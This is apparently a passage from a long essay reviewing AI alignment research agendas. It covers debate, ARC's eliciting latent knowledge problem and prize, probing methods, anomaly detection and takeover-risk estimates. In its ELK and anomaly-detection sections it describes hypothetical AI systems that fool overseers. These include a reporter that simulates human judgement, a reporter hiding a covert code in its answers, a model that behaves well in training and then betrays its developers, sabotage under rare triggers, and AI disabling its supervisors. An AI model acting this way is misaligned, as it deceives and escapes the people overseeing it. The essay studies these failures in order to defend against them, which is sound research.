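When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes for breaking hard questions into easier ones that language models could help answer. Irving later moved to DeepMind and then to AISI, which he left because it suited his partner to return to the United States. Resolution, which he co-founded under the name Sequent, has its main office in Berkeley.

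Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), its only initial funder. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

The money is poor evidence that informed people now believe in debate. Debate is only one of the approaches Resolution is pursuing, and Irving's guess about what will eventually work combines scalable oversight, the area debate belongs to, with learning theory and the study of model personalities. The founders also promoted the organisation on the basis of speed and scale. They argue that AI systems can now do useful mathematics, and that theory is easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Automating theory could help the work on debate protocols,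 which is mostly theorems, but it will not establish whether human judges behave as the theorems assume.

### Answered or narrowed?

Debate survived mostly because researchers narrowed what they claimed for it. In 2018 they hoped that a limited judge could supervise almost any reasoning the debaters could do. The best current result covers problems with a stable argument whose every part the debaters can answer. For those problems the repair works in theory, because a liar can no longer win just by hiding a flaw from everyone. On other problems, a truthful debater may lose. A year after the prover-estimator protocol appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He added that the problem probably threatens every method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves, once people can no longer reliably check the results.

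Judged by the same standards as the other agendas, debate has persisted without much distortion. OpenAI's researchers published the damaging result themselves, and the later papers state which arguments they exclude. Irving's conviction probably mattered most to the theory, since he co-wrote both repairs after Barnes and Christiano had turned to other work. It mattered less to the experiments, many of which other groups ran without him, and by 2026 Li and colleagues were improving the theory without him too. The weakest part of his position, as with Gao's, is that he has named no result that would make him give up debate. As long as models cannot sustain a long argument, he can say that the decisive experiment is still to come.

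Christiano took the other route that he and Barnes had described. If debate cannot always bring out what a model has learned, researchers might look for a way to make the model output it directly.

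## What became of eliciting latent knowledge?

Christiano wanted a model that would report its own knowledge, including facts no human judge could check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for ARC, Christiano's research group, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Even when they assumed that debate worked perfectly, they could not solve it.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, someone keeps a diamond in a vault whose defences are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that would produce a good-looking one.

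The search may find a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The predicted video would show the diamond in place, but the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without keeping track of the tampering, so the fact the owner needs is somewhere in its calculations. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the search could then find plans that fool those too, and the owner would have to keep adding more.

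The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the developers train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. They hope it will also be honest about the hard cases.

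Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches that record for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

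Both answer yes when the diamond is plainly safe and no when a thief clumsily covers the camera. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The training data contain no correctly labelled cases of that kind, and if people mislabel one, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. A model that predicts whether code works and a model that predicts what the engineer would say both score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues proved that if a training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well in training,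 and the evaluator would make mistakes on some cases outside training, the method may produce the model that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not rule out methods that look inside the network. Real training also finds some solutions more easily than others, though nobody knows whether this favours honesty. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the mismatch between their concepts that ARC thought was a crucial part of the problem.

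### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker has to show that this world is coherent and that the model's answers in it clearly don't match its latent knowledge, but not that the world is likely. The builder must then find a flaw in the scenario or propose another strategy.

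The Alignment Research Center (ARC) insisted on methods that work in the worst case because it feared that a method good enough for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Worst-case analysis is also fast, since researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one. ARC acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

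In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that people could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training should favour the translator. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all 100. This reporter passes, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

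The builder then has AI assistants teach people the missing physics, using debate or a similar method to keep the assistants honest. The breaker answers that training a network can be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that added only a little to the resources needed for training, so people might still understand less than the predictor when those resources ran out.

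After better data failed, the builder proposed favouring the translator by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so it might be more complex than a translator, which needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the rule for turning atoms into "three people are in the room" could be more complicated than the simulator.

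Another proposal was to penalise reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. The breaker imagined a robber who tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then tries to steal the diamond. In that case the predictor computes what people will believe before it computes whether the theft succeeds, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

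None of the strategies survived, but Christiano and colleagues thought several had exposed weaknesses in the counterexamples. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

### The prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve ELK. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

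The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals. ARC awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It also described a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. True answers ought to help more than answers that match a human's mistaken impression. But a reporter could hide a code in its answers. Even if it can answer only yes or no, it can use questions nobody can check, such as those about the dark side of the moon, to pass information unrelated to the true answers.

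Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing a fake video goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the camera. The human simulator then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answers barely change. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest translation of such a predictor would also change abruptly.

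Abram Demski, then at MIRI, suggested altering the predictor's state until the reporter changed one answer, then rerunning the predictor and checking whether the other answers still made sense. ARC replied that a reporter could learn to recognise the alteration and describe whatever a person would expect in the altered world. Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that each reporter had to differ only slightly from an honest predecessor. This could fail if the predictor acquired a completely new way of thinking, because a human simulator might then be easier to learn than an honest extension of the previous reporter.

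The contest produced no solution. ARC said that most entries explored ideas it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This is decent evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy answer, but much weaker evidence that no answer exists, because many of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the model's knowledge. The breaker was allowed to assume this, but nobody had shown that it was true of the networks people would build.

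### Looking for knowledge in real models

Other researchers looked for hidden knowledge in language models they already had. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no human labels and so has no human mistakes to copy. The researchers take a question, add "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and record the model's activations for each. They then train a probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

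(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25.

A probe that tracked what most people would answer, rather than what is true, could also meet these conditions by giving confident and opposite probabilities to "yes" and "no". The method's loss therefore cannot distinguish a translator from a human simulator, although one might be easier to find in practice. In a 2023 critique, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that probes of this kind failed to generalise even in basic ways.

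Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and created 12 datasets to test these models. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

This shows that a network can hold a correct answer in readable form while outputting a false one. The task was easier than the diamond problem because the researchers knew the correct answers and had caused the errors themselves. The vault's owner needs to recover facts that nobody can label, and the model may store them in concepts that no human has. Researchers who train one model to describe another's activations face the same difficulty.

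### Explanations instead of answers

In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stopped looking for a reporter and began trying to explain why a network produces its outputs. Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that it will treat objects as permanent, so ARC looked for something weaker than a proof, called a heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a structure that connects them. ARC said that making this presumption of independence precise was "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

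Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If numbers two apart were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one pair in 191. But numbers two apart are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by three lowers it to one in 127. Further corrections change the estimate less and less. The estimate improves as people notice more structure, though none of this proves anything about a particular pair.

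The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022, applies the idea to the vault. Developers gather cases in which the diamond really stayed put, and find an explanation for why the predictor expects the cameras to show it. The explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted video is the same but the explanation no longer applies, so the method should flag the plan. Developers don't have to ask the model a question, so there is no reporter that could turn into a human simulator.

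Christiano hoped the same method would catch a model that behaved well during training in order to survive it, then turned on its developers. He also proposed a test researchers could run straight away. They could give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and see whether a detector that had studied only the model's normal behaviour could recognise inputs containing the trigger.

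The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that had taken up ELK, tried several detectors based on how parts of a network contribute to its output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently did better than simpler methods that use only the activations. Some methods worked very well on many tasks but not all, and detection improved when the team judged whole batches of inputs together. The results gave no sign that a detector would gain much from being mechanistic, though they did not test ARC's proposal, which still lacked a definition of an explanation.

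### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the most detailed public critic of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had worked there. In 2025 he published a sequence of posts about obstacles to the agenda, and ARC drew attention to it on its blog.

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate dangerous anomalies from harmless novelty. If the robber sent a swarm of nanobots and the AI defended the diamond with a swarm of its own, the diamond would be safe, but the usual explanation might not apply because nothing like this happened in the training cases. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi feared that even a new type of drill could trigger one.

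ARC's answer was that tampering is fragile. If someone deletes half the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If they do the same to an honest defence of the vault, the cameras may show that the diamond has gone, but they will all agree. ARC could look for disagreement between the cameras and ignore anything that was merely strange.

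Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but could see several ways for it to fail. If an AI hired people to do the tampering, half a plan could produce no tampering at all. An honest AI might be protecting every camera from a robber trying to tamper with them. With half of its actions deleted, it would protect only some of the cameras, and the method would wrongly flag the AI for tampering. ARC accepted this last objection and had no solution. Matolcsi also couldn't see what heuristic arguments added to the idea, since researchers could disturb a model's activations and look for inconsistencies without them.

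Deception raised a different problem, because a model that behaves well to gain power and later betrays its developers to gain power has arguably acted for the same reason throughout. If reasons were defined broadly enough that a detector did not flag nanobots, it might not flag the betrayal either.

ARC often worked on a simpler case, in which developers already have a slow model they trust and want to know when a faster, untrusted model would give a different answer. Matolcsi doubted that the trusted model would help much. A strong chess network often picks the same move as a search of every possible game, but he could not imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to the steps of that search. His larger worry was that nobody knew what the algorithms ARC needed would look like.

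The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not answered that last complaint for anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda in 2026, describes the method as mostly set aside for now. Its author cannot explain how it would work and suspects none of his colleagues can either, though many are still optimistic. Nobody has stated the hope that it will work as a precise conjecture.

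### Failures too rare to sample

ARC had a second use for explanations, estimating the probability of a failure that is too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model will sabotage its developers only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of sabotage is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester who tried random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to expect a single failure. At a billion inputs a second, that would take more than 30 years. If the tester can see each condition separately inside the model, about a million inputs are enough to expect one example of each. With roughly 100 million inputs per condition, the tester could estimate each condition's probability to an accuracy of about 10% and multiply the three estimates together.

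This shortcut works only if the tester can find the conditions and they are independent. If the same unusual event triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. So the method needs a way to find how the conditions are connected, which is also the hardest part of explaining a network.

### Beating sampling

Christiano was not at ARC for much of the work that followed. In April 2024 the US government named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners of the ELK prize, led the theoretical work in his absence. ARC's evaluations team had already become a separate organisation, METR.

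Work on eliciting latent knowledge sped up in 2025. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest they had seen there. Christiano had not left completely, since one post from this period names him as a collaborator.

Much of the progress came from a new target, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network architecture and any level of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic estimator works from the weights and does not rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour will resemble examined behaviour.

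The *Mike's-Eye View* post illustrates the rule with a problem about prime factors. Every number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who checks 1,000 numbers might find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40. Sampling means dividing that total by 1,000, which gives an estimate of 0.04. Mechanistic estimation is based on the presumption that the scores are independent and average zero, so the 1,000 known scores carry no information about the rest. The total is therefore divided by 2³⁰, which gives an estimate of about 0.00000004.

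The second estimate is better here because the true average is very close to zero. The estimate could be badly wrong if the scores had a hidden pattern. ARC holds that someone could then point out the pattern, and the estimator could take it into account.

A single neuron in a neural network might have two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard bell curve, with weights of 3 and 4. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling would take around 20,000 pairs of inputs to get within about 1%.

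Deeper layers are harder because neurons that share inputs have related outputs. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, works one layer at a time, carrying forward the averages, the variances and finer measures of how the outputs vary together. Tracking more of these measures takes more computation but gives a better estimate. For fully connected networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling. It has also launched a public contest to improve on its estimators for these networks.

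The result supports ARC's technical claim for random weights, the case where the presumption of independence is most likely to hold. Training adjusts a real model's weights together until they produce useful behaviour. Safety researchers need to understand that coordination, which random weights lack.

### What ARC still cannot explain

To deal with trained networks, ARC calls for "advice", a description of the structure that made a simple estimate fail. ARC relies on its no-coincidence principle, that any behaviour a heuristic argument would predict to be very unlikely has a structural reason. Its best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of a few board games and a learning algorithm could, in principle, regenerate the game-playing network AlphaZero. But that program would take a very long time to run, so useful advice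 might be a series of longer programs that run faster.

Even a complete copy of a network may not reveal its structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. A network could in theory be just as opaque. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

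Real inputs create a further problem, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have shaped the model to do. ARC's researchers have spent very little time on this part, although they now think it consists of definite technical questions.

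If all the pieces worked, developers would use the recorded structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that number. They would also need a precise mathematical measure of good behaviour, which the *Mike's-Eye View* post calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to turn structure into better estimates. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining its collection of tiny trained models would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have used the weights of several of these models, including one with 432 parameters, to calculate their accuracy exactly. The code is private, so outsiders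 cannot check the claim.

Christiano kept a government post for one day a week, at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### One agenda or several?

ARC presents all this as one agenda. It says on its website that it is working on outperforming random sampling, and it still refers readers to the 2021 report for the wider plan.

Christiano's replies to comments on his return support that description. A commenter asked how an explanation would reveal that a chess-playing model had decided not to play well. Christiano said that the explanation would never show this directly, but that an estimate of the model's chance of winning would come out lower. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. He said this estimate would jump once the model started trying to take over, unless the takeover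 would also fool the investigators. To address that case, he suggested asking about a much more thorough investigation, with all the AI systems shut down. He accepted that this was not bulletproof, and that ARC would eventually have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe and not just to the observations. This is the same problem as in the 2021 vault example, where the owner needed to know whether the diamond was there and not just what the camera showed.

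ARC's work could be called a succession of agendas because its measure of success has changed so much. In 2021 a solution had to make a model answer questions honestly. ARC now tries to estimate the average output of random networks, which have learned nothing and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. It has also mostly stopped working on anomaly detection, which was the most direct way to apply explanations to the original diamond problem.

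ARC seems to have learned from this agenda, though mainly about what doesn't work. It gave up on reporters after trying many ways to favour honest ones, and it announced and explained each change of method. It also kept its original aim and says openly which parts are missing, so by Lakatos's standard the agenda's champions have behaved well. The later work did not depend on one champion, since it went faster under Hilton while Christiano was mostly elsewhere.

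Estimates for random networks could keep improving for years without bringing anyone closer to eliciting a model's latent knowledge, much as Carnap's theory of scientific evidence ended in problems about coloured balls. ARC's researchers seem aware of this danger. The *Mike's-Eye View* post says that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure would be "a huge red flag", and Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up any method that does not scale as well as training does. The tiny trained networks are the natural place to apply both tests, because researchers could not blame a failure there on the networks' size.

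## Did the champions expect to succeed?

At least two of these champions spent years on ideas their peers doubted without being sure the ideas would work. Christiano has said several times that his agenda will probably miss its main goal, and Irving says he doesn't know what will work. They were more optimistic about how soon progress would come and, perhaps, about how much success would be worth.

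### The odds they gave

In 2021 Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looked as if it would work even in the worst case, which he thought was high enough to be worth gambling on. By October 2023 ARC had turned from training honest reporters to explaining neural networks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, Christiano gave the new project a 10–20% chance of its best outcome, in which the explanations are accurate and work for everything ARC wants to use them for. He called the project "crazily ambitious" and said it might be impossible, because the properties ARC wanted from an explanation might be incoherent or intractably hard to achieve. He thought partial results were more likely.

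In August 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, do this for models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. It would also have to finish before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete.

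The three estimates show that Christiano didn't become more confident as he spent more years on the work, even after ARC's unusually productive 2025. They don't prove that he lost confidence, because they have different targets and only the last has an explicit deadline.

His 10% is also lower than his view of the underlying theory would suggest. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If those chances were, say, 90% and 45%, there would be about a 40% chance that both claims are true. An overall chance of 10% would then mean that, even if both are true, the Alignment Research Center has only about a one in four chance of building working methods in time. Its plan for building them still lacks several parts.

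Irving has not given a probability that debate will work. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was hope of understanding training better, even on a short timescale, but that "hope is not like a lot of probability" and people should just try. The founders of Resolution know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. They are also not confident that AI systems will automate enough of the research in time, even if those systems aren't scheming against them.

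Resolution's answer is to try several approaches. If it had six independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

But the approaches are not independent. Several depend on theory being useful for understanding real neural networks, and they could all fail together if it isn't. Irving's own guess about what will work also combines three approaches, so one success might not be enough. The organisation's overall odds could therefore be much closer to those of a single approach than the calculation implies.

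Nanda, too, says he was working on a long shot, with a low chance of an enormous benefit. Wiblin summed up his later view by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had was "probably dead". However, Nanda was recalling his old odds after sparse autoencoders had disappointed him, so he may remember being less hopeful than he was. He could also have been hopeful about sparse autoencoders but doubtful about the larger goal. Only a statement from the time could settle what he expected.

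Olah's *Zoom In* warned in 2020 that some of its claims might be wrong, but did not say how likely that was. Olah has also drawn a graph of different views on how hard alignment will be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses it to defend a position close to the one labelled "Anthropic", which takes seriously the possibility that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. The graph is little help in judging Olah's confidence in his own agenda, because someone can hold that view and still expect interpretability to work, or expect alignment to be easier and interpretability to fail.

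The evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares is weaker still. MIRI gave no probabilities in its 2019 progress report or in its admission of failure a year later. Their estimated chance of success might have fallen from 50% to 10%, which would suggest earlier overconfidence, or from 5% to 1%, which would not.

Dewey, a sceptic, gave MIRI's older agenda a 10–20% chance of helping significantly, which is close to the chance Christiano gives his own agenda of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals. Dewey was the more pessimistic, because significant help is an easier target. Still, a champion and a sceptic can give an agenda similar odds and disagree about whether someone should spend years on it.

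### Modesty as a sales pitch

Christiano published his 10% estimate in a post that advertised two jobs, and Resolution's founders said that all their bets could fail in a post that also gave their fundraising target. Admitting a low chance of success can help attract support, even though we might expect recruiting and fundraising to push estimates up. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2017 because it saw a small chance of great value, so low odds need not put donors off, and admitting them makes the claim of great value easier to believe.

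Christiano seems to know this. When he played down what ARC's methods could do for checking software, Patel called him "too honest to be a salesman". Christiano replied that playing them down was a kind of sales, because people who hear the idea tend to think it is too good to be possible.

There are still some reasons to believe him. He gave low odds in both 2023 and 2026, and he told Patel that more people should be working on mechanistic interpretability than on ARC's project. ARC also directs readers of its blog to Matolcsi's objections, which are far more discouraging than a probability alone. These are reasons to think he is sincere, but his 10% estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

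### Why a 10% chance can be enough

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. He did not publish the calculation, but it would have roughly this form:

fall in risk = starting risk × added chance of success × share of risk that success removes

The added chance is smaller than the full 10% if ARC or someone else might reach the same goals later without the work it is doing now. Suppose that the work adds four percentage points and that success would halve the risk. Then the fall is

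0.20 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. This split is only an illustration, and Christiano's total also includes smaller ways in which ARC might help. Halving the risk does fit his other views, though. He thinks a takeover could happen because developers apply adequate methods badly, and better explanations might do little about that.

Low odds can justify full commitment if success would reduce the risk enough. Suppose a safer project had a 90% chance of working but would remove only 1% of the risk. On average it would reduce the risk by 0.9%, less than half of what Christiano expects from ARC. Someone who accepted both estimates should work at ARC, even though its main plan would probably fail. Christiano accepts something like this argument. He thinks very few other options compete with the next few years at ARC, and that if every project with similar resources were as promising,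 some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk.

The argument applies to one more researcher or one more dollar. It does not imply that everyone should join the same project. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether Resolution might put everything into a single bet if time looked very short, he gave three reasons against it. Extra computing power spent on one area usually brings diminishing returns. People may still be arguing about timing a week before someone trains a superintelligence, so there may be no clear moment to make the switch. And staff need to know that the organisation won't suddenly drop them because it has lost interest in their area.

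The larger problem is that the answer depends on three numbers that nobody can check:

| Starting risk | Added chance of success | Share of risk removed by success | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 points | half | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 10 points | a fifth | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 4 points | a tenth | 0.08 points |
| 20% | 0.5 points | half | 0.05 points |
| 5% | 4 points | half | 0.1 points |
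| 60% | 4 points | half | 1.2 points |

The first two rows reach the same total from quite different estimates of the parts, so even a reader who trusts Christiano's total cannot tell from it what he believes about each part. The safer project would cut a 20% risk by 0.18 points, and in the third and fourth rows one less favourable guess is enough to make it the better choice.

Christiano has worried about the starting risk for a long time. In December 2021 he told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on alignment research, that the failure to align AI made the future 10–20% worse in expectation. This suggests that his sense of the stakes has been fairly steady, although the figure isn't the chance of a takeover. A steady estimate can still be wrong, and whether or not a takeover happens, we couldn't tell from that one outcome whether the risk beforehand was 5%, 20% or 60%.

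Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle keep working until AI is broadly superhuman. A commenter on his return to ARC thought he was too hopeful about other people's work. The commenter saw no technique in use that might scale further, and thought most current alignment work consisted of adjusting the tasks and rewards used in training. If that is right, the starting risk is probably higher and a backup plan is worth more, so Christiano would be understating the case for ARC.

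He is most open to the charge of overconfidence on the third input. He admits that ARC will probably not achieve its most ambitious goals, but says that after thinking about alignment for a very long time he is "convinced" that success would be transformative, a belief no experiment has tested.

Another commenter argued that researchers cannot determine whether a network is aligned by examining the network alone, however well they explain it. Whether an employee served a manager's intentions depends on what the manager wanted, whether the manager was mistaken and how the work affected other people. Similarly, the same computation in a model might produce honest help in one setting and manipulation in another. Researchers could not learn which differences matter from even a complete explanation of how the model works.

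The objection is persuasive about alignment in the broad sense of doing what people want, but less so about the calculation above, which is about takeovers. People disagree about what counts as manipulation, but nearly everyone would recognise a disaster if they saw an AI system disabling the people who supervise it. Christiano accepts that ARC would still need to deal with takeovers that nobody can see. Until it does, "half" is a guess about how well an undeveloped method would work on AI systems that haven't been built.

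### What would make them stop?

Knowing when to give up is especially important when the odds are low, because a champion who expects to fail can treat every failure as normal, even those that would alarm someone who expected to win.

In late 2022, Christiano wrote in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that if a decisive solution to alignment were clearly impossible, ARC should change how it did research and would have a strong reason to do more empirical work. He used "decisive solution" to mean a method that provably has certain good properties under robust assumptions about machine learning, together with a convincing argument that those properties remove the reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower humanity.

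This condition is hard to meet because researchers can fail to find a solution for decades without showing that none exists. If they stop only when a solution is clearly impossible, they can continue almost indefinitely. Christiano also thought that decisive solutions accounted for only a minority of ARC's expected impact. If ARC could define an explanation but not find one for every model, it might still produce useful algorithms, a precise goal for interpretability, or clear examples of where explanation is intractable. Resolution's founders similarly count proof that alignment is difficult as a useful result, and they stayed outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" about it. It is reasonable to value these outcomes, but doing so means that almost any result can count in an agenda's favour.

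His newer condition is easier to test. He says ARC is prepared to give up a method that doesn't scale as well as training. Suppose explaining a small model takes as much compute as training it, but every tenfold increase in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in compute for the explanation. After three such increases, the explanation would take a thousand times as much compute as training, and no developer would pay for it. Researchers could measure this trend on small networks without waiting for dangerous ones. But the condition applies to a method, so ARC could drop one method after another and still keep the agenda.

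The other agendas have mostly had targets or reviews instead of stopping conditions. Amodei's 2027 target for interpretability has a date and a fairly clear outcome, but it does not commit Anthropic to do anything if the target is missed. When MIRI announced its decisions of 2020 and 2024, it explained them without citing a test it had set beforehand. Open Philanthropy's 2016 warning about renewing its grant to MIRI came closest to a stopping condition, but the funder gave MIRI much more money the next year. The conditional part of Resolution's grant does not depend on whether debate or anything else works.

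Nanda's team came closest to setting a test and acting on the result when it stopped prioritising research on sparse autoencoders, but it had not said in advance that a bad result would make it stop. The team now recommends proxy tasks, which provide a similar check during ordinary work because a project that makes no difference to its task has visibly failed. Using these tasks, a team could find out within weeks that it should drop a technique, but not whether the tasks are good stand-ins for future dangers.

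The people who stopped had not set conditions in advance for stopping. ARC has named such conditions, but none has yet led it to give up its agenda. MIRI and Nanda's team show that champions can respond to bad news without a formal rule, but outsiders could not have known beforehand how much bad news would lead them to stop.

Christiano's claim that there is a significant chance of ARC recognising failure within 6 to 12 months is a forecast, and his earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. The 2021 report on ELK hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Late that year, ARC divided its plan into three steps:

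1. Define what counts as an explanation.
2. Find explanations for important behaviours.
3. Check whether a new case of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives.

Christiano called the second step, automatic explanation, the main technical risk. He expected it to take up closer to 30% than 70% of ARC's research, partly because it would be much easier to discuss once ARC had a better definition. He expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. More than three years later, ARC had better ways to estimate what random networks do but had mostly set aside the anomaly detection that the third step was meant to make possible.

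Christiano was therefore modest about the agenda as a whole but too hopeful about at least one of its parts. Researchers often misjudge milestones, and this is not much of a fault, but it matters when people are supposed to use the milestone to decide whether to continue. If by August 2027 ARC has neither explained one of its tiny trained networks nor said that the bet has failed, donors should ask for a new date and a named result before they treat the delay as bad luck.

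## Did champions widen the search or narrow it?

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it is useful to have people trying different ones. Champions keep working on approaches that are out of fashion, and one whose agenda fails may still have helped if nobody else would have tried it. But champions also attract followers, and if newcomers defer to a respected researcher and join the same agenda, fewer people are left to try anything else.

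Someone who doubts a research agenda can still want others to champion it. Potts writes that if he preferred improving models to stopping to analyse them, as some AI researchers do, he would hope somebody was willing to take the opposite position. He saw reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, go from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject in the field in 2022, and he worries about the damage he could do by steering people away from topics that later turn out to matter.

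The complaint about a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah reflects the opposite worry, that a champion can narrow the search. Olah's early work on circuits clearly gave the field a new approach. We can't tell whether his later influence kept it from pursuing others, because nobody has a record of what his followers would otherwise have done.

### Counting people and papers

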